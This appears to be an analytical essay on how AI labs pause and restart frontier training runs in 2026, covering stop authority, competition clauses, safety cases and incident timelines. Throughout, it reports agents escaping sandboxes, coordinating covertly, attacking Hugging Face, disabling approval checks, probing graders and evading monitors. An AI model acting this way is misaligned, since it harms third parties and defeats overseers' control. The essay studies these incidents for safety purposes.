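Alongside the vetoes, the September guidelines include a rule that the senior managers in charge of a training run, such as a research head or a vice-president of research, should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident. IT之家 reports that this responsibility should count in their performance reviews, to encourage training teams to take up safety and alignment work on their own initiative.

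Holding managers accountable for incidents in their own performance reviews addresses a weakness of vetoes. If safety is only the reviewers' responsibility, a training team can treat the safety case as paperwork to get past them. A manager whose performance review suffers after an incident has a reason to build the containment properly from the start. The people who decide how much risk to take also bear some of the consequences of an incident, though their share remains tiny compared with what outsiders could lose.

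The rule could backfire if the company counts incidents and marks managers down for each one. The owners of a run are well placed to describe a breach as a misconfiguration or to press for less sensitive monitors. They would be more tempted to do so if OpenAI adopted another of thezvi's suggestions, that a model's attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. The suggestion is good because a blocked attempt gives warning before any harm is done, but it would add many more incidents to a manager's record. It would be safer to judge managers on how quickly they reported a problem, whether they paused when the rules required it and how well they repaired the cause, and to reserve serious penalties for concealment.

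Responsibility for an incident is different from authority over a pause. If the manager who answers for the run can also overrule the on-call engineer's pause, the main protection against a bad decision is the manager's performance review, which comes months later.

The job security of safety staff matters too, since leadership can remove a person more easily than it can change a published rule. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They then published an open letter to the board and several company safety bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the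 company replied that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking up.

Outsiders can't judge which account of the dismissals is right. Either way, an engineer who is about to halt an expensive run will think about what may happen to her afterwards. Stop authority is more secure if the person who holds it can't lose her job for pausing in good faith, and if a body outside the research organisation, such as the board committee, has to approve her removal.

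### When a rival is ahead

Critics of voluntary safety policies doubt that any of these arrangements would survive competition. A company that loses its lead because of a pause could also lose customers, investors and staff, and the people who can overrule a pause feel that pressure most. Two of the leading laboratories address competition in their policies, in different ways.

OpenAI's clause, in the section of its 2025 framework on "marginal risk", concerns a rival's safeguards. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's own. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if all of these conditions hold:

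- OpenAI assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges that it is making the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause can end a pause indirectly, although it doesn't mention pauses or a rival's lead. A lower standard for safeguards can allow the company to release a High model that it was holding back.

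OpenAI's reason is that a rival's reckless release raises the risk for everyone and makes OpenAI's own safeguards less useful. This is plausible for misuse. If a terrorist can get instructions for a weapon from another company's model, a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents much less harm. The reasoning is much weaker when a running agent causes the harm itself. Another laboratory's escaped agent doesn't make it any safer for OpenAI to run its own agents with fewer restrictions, and a second escape would add to the harm. The clause doesn't distinguish between these cases, although its first condition should rule out most cases of the second kind if OpenAI applies it strictly.

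Stelling and colleagues object that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards could weaken across the whole industry. OpenAI's third condition prevents the crudest version of this, in which two companies take turns undercutting each other, because OpenAI must stay above the rival it cites. But a company could still keep lowering its standards to just above those of the least careful developer. The first condition has a similar weakness, because ten companies could each conclude correctly that their own change adds little to the total risk, while the ten changes together add a great deal. Leadership also decides whether the conditions are met, and it has the most to gain from deciding that they are.

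Anthropic's policy changed more sharply. Version 2.2 committed the company to pausing training or withdrawing a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A footnote, similar to OpenAI's clause, allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

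| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a rival must do | Release a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | Be level, ahead or not far behind |
| What the company may then do | Lower its own safeguards, within limits | Continue without pausing |
| Stated reason | Its safeguards can no longer reduce the risk as much | A lone pause would let less careful developers set the pace |

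Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the world may end up less safe, because the careful developer loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. This argument has some force for a long halt to a company's whole programme, where months of delay could change which company leads.

But every laboratory can believe it is the careful one. If all of them adopted Anthropic's condition, only a company with a significant lead would ever pause. In a close race, when companies are most tempted to take less care, no company would have such a lead, so none would pause. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

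The argument is also much weaker for small pauses. Stopping one suspicious session, or even a training run for an afternoon, will not give a competitor the lead. A company could accept everything Anthropic says about unilateral halts and still give its on-call staff an unconditional right to stop individual agents. A policy that allowed shorter pauses regardless of competition, and reserved any exception for halts of weeks or months, would put the company at very little competitive disadvantage.

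Events in 2026 count somewhat against the view that leaders will always put the race first. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model proved more deceptive than its predecessor and more prone to exceed its authority. According to thezvi, Anthropic then had a clear lead at the top of the market, which would mean OpenAI held back a model while it was behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal business decision, since the model would not have been good for users. His explanation makes the cancellation weaker evidence, because a company could withhold a product its customers would dislike for commercial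 reasons alone.

In these cases OpenAI's leaders also seem to have agreed with the decision. The cases show that leadership will sometimes choose to stop, but the objection is about disagreements in which safety staff want to stop and leadership doesn't. A company can prepare for those by making a pause harder to overrule. It could require anyone who overrules one to put the decision and the reasons in writing and send them to the board's safety committee the same day. The agent would stay paused until the committee had had a fixed time to object, though leadership would still have the final say in most cases.

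## What it takes to restart

A restart can undo a pause as completely as an order overruling it. If an engineer stops a training run on Friday and the head of the run can restart it on Monday because the schedule is slipping, the pause may last only for the weekend.

The pressure to restart a paused project grows every day, even if nobody has reduced the danger. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. This account relies on unnamed employees and on messages the reporters saw, and it concerns tests that were already going ahead, not a restart. But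 a paused project is under similar pressure, because it usually keeps its release date and has less time to meet it. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI has since said that stopping its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

### Three restart conditions

A company can end a pause because a set time has passed, because engineers have fixed the known fault, or because someone has produced positive evidence that the system is now safe enough.

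| Restart condition | What someone must show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Time has passed | Only the date | Whether anything has changed |
| The known fault is fixed | The same failure cannot happen again | Other routes to the same harm, and why the agent looked for one |
| Positive evidence of safety | The system and its safeguards work acceptably in the conditions where it will run | Failures that the tests did not provoke |

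A time limit suits a pause meant only to give people time, such as holding a session overnight until its user is awake. It is a poor condition for restarting after a serious pause, because it changes the default from staying paused to resuming unless someone proves the agent dangerous before the deadline.

The condition for ending a pause can't be inferred from its length. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, which it described as the time it needed to harden its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there", where "there" means meeting the new requirements.

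Fixing the known fault is often enough for ordinary software, but a persistent agent may look for another. After OpenAI's security team repaired the Artifactory service in early July and evaluations resumed, the agents found a new route to the internet within days. A repair is still a sensible condition for restarting if the cause lies outside the model, such as a misconfigured monitor that raised a false alarm. It is a stronger condition when it covers more than one fault. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI kept many workloads paused in August until it had moved them to upgraded environments.

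OpenAI set a more demanding condition for its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It held the run back while it trained models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Problems are cheaper and safer to find in small runs, but some behaviour may appear only in the large one.

Whether more testing justifies the delay depends on how likely it is that the system is still dangerous. Call that probability q, and let H be the harm it would do, d the share of dangerous systems that the test would detect, and T the cost of the test, including the delay. Restarting at once has an expected loss of q × H. Testing first has an expected loss of T + (1 − d) × q × H, so testing is better when

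d × q × H > T

Suppose the harm would be $50 million, and a week of testing costs $1 million and would detect 80% of dangerous systems. Testing is then worthwhile if q is above 2.5%. A team that thinks there is a 10% chance its repair failed would reduce its expected loss by testing, from $5 million to $2 million including the cost of the test. Waiting a week without testing has a d of zero, so the company pays for the delay without reducing the risk. The formula leaves out the cost of a second repair if the test finds a fault, which would raise the threshold somewhat.

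### How OpenAI restored its long-running model

OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model after the model got past a sandbox and a credential scanner. Besides closing those two gaps, OpenAI then turned the failures it had observed into adversarial evaluations, which are tests designed to provoke misconduct. It says these tests are most useful when their tasks match real work in kind and length. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better, which kept it aligned through longer runs, and added the monitor that can pause a session.

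OpenAI then replayed a small set of the old situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, but they missed the attempts to enter colleagues' machines and to kill every process. They also missed a case in which the model started a second Codex session with the usual approval checks switched off. The model did this to reach a tool it could have used with the checks on.

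OpenAI rated this miss, like the others, as low in severity. That is reasonable if severity means the damage done, but the case is more concerning than its outcome suggests. An agent that starts a helper with fewer checks has weakened the protections the restart depends on, even if it did so only to open a project-tracking tool.

The replay is good evidence that the new safeguards work better on failures OpenAI already knew about, but it is too small to establish how often they would miss something serious. OpenAI hasn't published the number of situations replayed. Suppose there were 20 and the safeguards missed nothing serious. If the true rate of serious misses were 14%, this result would still happen about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, OpenAI would need about 300 results with no serious misses.

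Even 300 would be reassuring only if future failures resembled past ones. OpenAI chose these situations because the model had already misbehaved in them, and the same failures had guided the design of the safeguards. A monitor might therefore do well on them but miss failures its designers had not seen. The remedy is to withhold some incidents from the people who build the monitor and use them only in the replay. OpenAI has not said whether it did so.

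Another difficulty is that a rerun can go well by chance, because the model, as OpenAI acknowledges, won't necessarily repeat a misaligned action. If it misbehaves in 30% of reruns, five in a row will be free of misbehavior 17% of the time even if nothing has improved. Repeating each situation many times with both the old and the new safeguards would show whether the new ones made a difference.

OpenAI's later replay of the Hugging Face incident, which BusinessToday reported, avoided this problem by giving the monitors a recording. Because the agents' actions in a recording are the same every time, it is a good test of how soon an alert would come. It can't show how the agents would have reacted to an intervention, but running the model again can, so a team deciding on a restart has reason to use both methods.

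The last step in OpenAI's restoration of the model was limited access, which adds evidence that neither kind of replay can supply because people give the model new tasks. OpenAI reported weeks without serious circumvention, which supports the restart, but it could have reported the same if the model had evaded both its monitor and its users. OpenAI had also trained the model further during the pause, so evidence about the old version applied only partly to the restored one.

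### What a safety case contains

A safety case brings evidence of this kind together so that other people can challenge it. It contains a claim that the system is safe enough, evidence such as test results and design records, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. It also specifies the use and conditions to which the claim applies. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal for AI, holds that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It counts training and fine-tuning as development, so the idea extends to a paused training run.

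The argument is the easiest part to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI framework for using evidence alone to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. To get from a low score on a hacking test to that claim, somebody has to argue that the test was hard enough, that the model performed as well as it could, and that an attacker with more time would do no better.

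Defining the setting is harder for an agent than for most machines. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the parts of the world the designer is responsible for. A boundary that is too narrow leaves some risks unaddressed, and one that is too wide makes the designer answer for things nobody can control. Engineers then specify the conditions in which they claim the system is safe, usually considering its intended use rather than deliberate attack. An agent may start helpers, acquire new tools or attack its own sandbox, so the boundary can move during a task and the attacker may be inside it. Long concludes that engineers who apply these methods to advanced AI immediately run into unsolved scientific problems.

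### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's September guidelines would require structured safety documentation for restarting a frontier reinforcement learning run, just as for starting one. The guidelines' three parts cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation.

The technical part begins with training, where teams should use AI agents and human reviewers to find faulty tasks, and adjust the graders, which score the model's work, to penalise cheating. The Indian Express reports that teams should also track whether a model recognises tests and set thresholds that would block it. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't reward it for hiding its intentions.

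To test containment, teams should repeatedly attack the sandbox and the systems around it, using saved copies of the model from the frontier run. The tests should include every service the model could touch, even an internet cache. Monitoring should have high recall, meaning it catches nearly all real cases even if it raises more false alarms. Teams should store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them later.

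The operational part is meant to expose weak arguments in the safety case. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone other than the author writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers with vetoes then read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that teams should also be able to find everywhere a misaligned model's output was later used, such as data it generated or grades it gave other models.

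After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause in training. They might repeat part of the training with one component removed, or have the model continue many times from the same point to see how often the behaviour returns. During the investigation, staff should get regular updates and be able to request the original records. The company should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings afterwards.

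OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity. An approved safety case for a training run therefore gives less assurance than the name suggests. thezvi considers the guidelines a good list to aim for, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that they rely on listing risks, since a team can address every risk on its list and still miss one that nobody thought of.

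### Whether AI safety cases are safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and stays in use until the system is decommissioned. They find that most of the AI literature treats it as a justification for deployment, written after development and based mainly on failing to find anything wrong. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, with testing as only one of many steps.

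OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this criticism, since they cover how teams choose training data, build containment and respond to incidents, but they apply only to reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a safety case by stage, as in one proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. For example, a dangerous skill that a model learned in pretraining may first cause trouble during reinforcement learning.

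The criticism that safety cases can merely rubber-stamp a decision, which safety engineers call "paper safety", matters most at a restart, because the team already has a model and a deadline and needs a document that will let it continue. A dissent report makes rubber-stamping less likely, provided its author doesn't depend on the training team for a promotion.

The York paper is more convincing about what AI safety cases lack than about how to fill the gap. Its example is an illustrative diagram that uses evidence from published research and has not guided a decision about a real model. The paper concedes that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for frontier AI.

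In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that better methods would be enough, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Judgements will therefore be controversial, the pressure to continue will be strong, and companies may carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Westover is writing about outside auditors reviewing deployments, but the argument applies at least as strongly to a company reviewing its own restarts.

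This is a good reason to distrust broad claims such as "the model is aligned", but less of a reason to distrust narrow ones. A team that can't show what a model would do with internet access may still have good evidence that the model has no such access. If the team can't support even the narrow claim, the run should stay paused.

### Keeping the case current

A safety case can also set the conditions for the next pause. Each of its claims depends on assumptions about the model, its safeguards and its setting, and the team can list in advance the observations that would show each assumption to be false. If one of these observations occurs, the safety case no longer justifies running the system.

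Some of these observations contradict the claim directly, such as an agent reaching a network it was supposed to be unable to reach. Others undermine the evidence, as when researchers discover that the model recognised the tests or that a monitor was offline. A change of setting can also invalidate the case even if the agent hasn't misbehaved, because nobody has argued that it is safe with the new tool or group of users.

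An event can disprove some claims more easily than others. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research agreed to assess. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single confirmed attempt would disprove. Another is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. No alert could settle that claim, so it needs a scheduled review of the training evidence.

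Periodic review is too slow to be the only protection. Blockport reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to review its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. A training run may begin and end between two of these reviews. The September guidelines provide for a faster response. According to 卜, a team that discovers something that may invalidate a safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, should immediately begin a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

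Under that rule the team can pause without first proving that the case has failed. The person on call should be able to start the plan alone, since the senior reviewers may take days to meet. The owner of the run then has to investigate and repair the fault. Established practice also includes a hazard log, which is a running record of known dangers and the actions against them, and a named risk owner who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If the risk owner also runs the project, the reviewers should have to approve the restart too.

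The table shows one claim from an invented safety case for a training run.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Agents in this run cannot reach the live internet |
| Setting | One model, coding tasks, one research cluster and a fixed list of tools, for four weeks |
| Argument | The sandbox, the virtual machine and the cluster's firewall each block outside traffic, so an agent would have to defeat all three |
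| Evidence | An inspection of the network settings, and 200 failed escape attempts by a saved copy of the same model |
| Voiding event | Any connection from an agent in the run to an outside address |

In the second week, an agent gets a message out through the service that looks up internet addresses, a route similar to the one a model used at OpenAI in September. The message is harmless, but the claim is now false. Software stops the run, and the on-call engineer pauses two other runs that rely on the same barriers.

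The run's owner could correct the faulty setting within an hour, which would meet the condition that the known fault is fixed. The safety case would still be broken, because it depended on three separate barriers and one message passed them all. The 200 escape attempts had missed this route, so they are weaker evidence than they seemed. Before the run restarts, the team has to explain both failures, test every service the three barriers share, and repeat the escape attempts with address lookups included. The person who wrote the dissent report checks the new argument, and the reviewers decide whether to approve it. In the meantime, the team could continue with tasks that need no tools or network, under a separate safety case that doesn't depend on the broken barriers.

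## How laboratories stopped running systems in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed work on their most advanced models in the second half of 2026. Some decisions followed an attack on another organisation's computers, while others followed a test result or a change of plan before any harm occurred. The table gives the main dates and the delays between them.

| Case | First harmful act or warning | Developer noticed | Work stopped | Delay before noticing | Further delay before stopping | When work resumed |
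|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 8 days | 1 day | Gradually; some work was still on hold on 26 August |
| Two-week training pause (OpenAI) | None of its own | – | Probably by 4 August | – | – | Probably by 18 August |
| Astra's cyber capability (OpenAI) | Warning on 6 August | 6 August | 7 August | None | 1 day | As each workload met new controls |
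| Largest planned training run (OpenAI) | None of its own | – | On hold by 18 August | – | – | 28 August |
| Medicare access in Australia | June | August | Not known | 32 to 91 days | Not known | Not known |
| September escape (OpenAI) | 20 September | 20 September | 20 September | Under a day | Under a day | 1 October |
| Evaluation breaches (Anthropic) | April | By 30 July | By 31 August | At most 120 days | Not known | Training after several weeks |
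| Pretraining of the next model (Anthropic) | None | – | Postponed by 26 October | – | – | January at the earliest |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Fourteen days later, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

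That advice is easier to criticise in hindsight. ExploitGym tests whether agents can attack software, so some suspicious traffic was normal. But the agents were supposed to be working alone, and stopping them would have interrupted only one evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

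OpenAI's replay of the incident suggested that its newer monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. The June alert, from a tool the company already had, came two weeks before the breach. Better monitoring might have made the danger clearer, but OpenAI had this warning and made no decision to act on it. It is unclear who could have made that decision. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to an incident and who can stop a run or approve its restart, which suggests that staff were unsure about this at the time.

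The same confusion affected the first restart. The leaders who handled the Artifactory outage in early July did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had found it in June. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC.

Hugging Face ended the attack itself. The blogger Dubach, relaying the company's timeline, reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July and that its daily counts add up to 17,613 recorded actions. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face knew by then that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose it was. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI identified its own agents as the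 likely attackers only on 20 July, after a separate alert about activity inside its network led investigators to Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

OpenAI's halt came a week too late to protect Hugging Face, but it interrupted the agents' continuing attack on OpenAI, where they had gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. Responders stopped the active ExploitGym runs shortly after they began investigating. OpenAI then paused frontier models' use of code and internet tools across its research clusters, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

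OpenAI's products kept running throughout. Sol, which customers could already use, had also taken part in the attack, but the versions in the evaluation ran with fewer safeguards than the products did. OpenAI later tested how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This result supports the decision to leave the products running, but it can't have been the reason for it, because OpenAI ran the test afterward.

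OpenAI restored the work one workload at a time, so the halt has no single end date. Each workload had to meet conditions on its environment, network access, monitoring and review. On 26 August, 37 days after the first stop, some research was "slowly resuming" and some still needed more security work. Restoring work in stages limits the damage from a mistaken restart, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the halt remains in force.

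METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. METR's report, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were trying more to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked than to steal the answers. OpenAI put more weight on attempts to look up solutions, though it found that most of the agents already had the right answer but were unsure the scorer would accept it.

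A smaller stop might have worked under either explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Withdrawing them would have removed 22% of the evaluation and probably much of the reason for the attack. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during the run. If it had tracked that rate at the time, it could have intervened before the model reached ExploitGym. OpenAI learned both facts only afterwards, but it could now use either as a trigger.

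### A pause on a capability warning

OpenAI restricted work on Astra although Astra had not attacked anyone. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. The next day it announced that it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Work that met the controls continued.

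The pause was narrower than some descriptions suggested. Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, which under its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused but that some training and evaluations already met the new requirements.

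The framework's 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it is debatable whether OpenAI's response met that requirement. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical, and that its new controls were the safeguards the framework required. A critic could argue that a company that cannot rule out a dangerous capability should act as if the model has it. OpenAI partly accepted this by imposing the controls before it was sure whether Astra had such a capability, but it also decided for itself which work could continue.

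The two-week pause in reinforcement learning is harder to classify because OpenAI linked it to both the Hugging Face attack and the warning about Astra. The pause covered the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy. OpenAI has not published the exact dates, but if the pause had ended when the company announced it on 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The attack would then be the more likely trigger, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

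Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. That can be true only in a narrow sense, perhaps for models meant for release. OpenAI had already stopped training the model behind the attack on 25 July, and it had separately suspended staff access to its long-running model.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. On 26 August, it said it was still waiting for more evidence from smaller runs. It lifted the hold on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, the company's account from September. Because OpenAI described the run as "planned", the hold probably delayed its start rather than interrupting training. A safety team could order such a delay without intervening in a running system, though research staff would still lose time.

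### The September escape

On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. This seems to be the incident in which a person began reviewing the alert within three minutes but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI noticed much faster than it had in July, but was still slow to stop the run.

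OpenAI then extended the stop to training and internal use of its most capable models. An Associated Press report in Business Day dates the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. When the pause was over, however, OpenAI attributed it to the escape rather than to those incidents. It also counted 11 days from the start of the pause to 1 October, which puts the start on 20 September, five days before the date in the Associated Press report. Most likely, OpenAI stopped the affected run on the 20th, widened the pause over the following days, and counted from the first stop.

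OpenAI ended the pause after testing its repairs. When it announced the pause, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed what they had found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of the models.

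This condition was stricter than the one in July, when OpenAI had repaired Artifactory and carried on. But the company concluded only that its tests had revealed no way to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. A difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect, could have existed, so the restart still depended on somebody acting on an alert in time.

A list of repaired flaws does not show how many remain, either. OpenAI could estimate this from how often its teams found the same flaws. Suppose two teams working separately each find 10 flaws, and five appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the flaws the first team found, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws and that there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 15 between them, so about five remain. If only one flaw appeared on both lists, the estimated total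 would be 100 and 81 would remain. The estimate is probably too low because the method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, whereas both teams tend to miss the best-hidden ones.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. This delay was twice as long as the pause itself. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times. One weakness could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

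### Breaches that came to light months later

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of them in April. The attacks had ended by the time Anthropic noticed them, up to four months later, so the useful step was to identify other work that could fail in the same way. Anthropic said in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

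Halting a whole class of work suits this kind of problem, because the fault lay in how the company had set up its tests. Pausing only the models involved would have left other models running in the same faulty setups. Anthropic's models remained available to customers.

Less than two weeks before that post, Anthropic had sounded more confident about its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), from 19 August, reports Anthropic's claim that they prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. If the several-week pause was already over by the end of August, Anthropic had training on hold when it made this claim. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic saw the breaches as configuration mistakes rather than misbehaviour by its models, though readers of the first would not have expected the second.

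In Australia, an agent gained access to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, and its developer noticed in August, between 32 and 91 days later. A half-hour limit on reviewing alerts does not shorten such a delay, because the half hour starts only when somebody notices.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks", to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He added that the decision did not follow any incident, or a credible concern that one had occurred. *Amodei Declares That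 Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the relevant passage from the essay but called the delay a pause in its title.

"Delay" is the accurate word because the run had not begun. It also fits Amodei's view that a general pause in AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The delay is at least six weeks. A run planned for 1 November would have slipped by almost nine weeks even if it began on 1 January, and Anthropic may postpone it again.

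The decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei published his essay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic attributed the delay in the prospectus to protecting the weights from theft, while Amodei's essay also mentions alignment. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one.

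Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The effect on current sales was much smaller, since Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The company also used the time for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that it moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow, and that it had found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

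The essay also introduced a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though alignment, security and safety work may go ahead. This is a constraint, because the model can still run. The wait is intended to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement.

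The wait ends after 14 days, regardless of what staff have learned about the model. It is useful only if they spend that time testing the model and someone can extend the wait after a bad result. It also depends on distinguishing security from capabilities, which is hard because a better tool for finding faults in code could help with both. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic makes this distinction itself and that the essay doesn't provide for anyone to check whether the company keeps to the 14 days. Amodei conceded the general point when he wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. According to Diario TI, he presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

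### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, days after announcing the wider pause, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had shown more deception and overreach than in its predecessor. OpenAI said this model was not one of those it had paused, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

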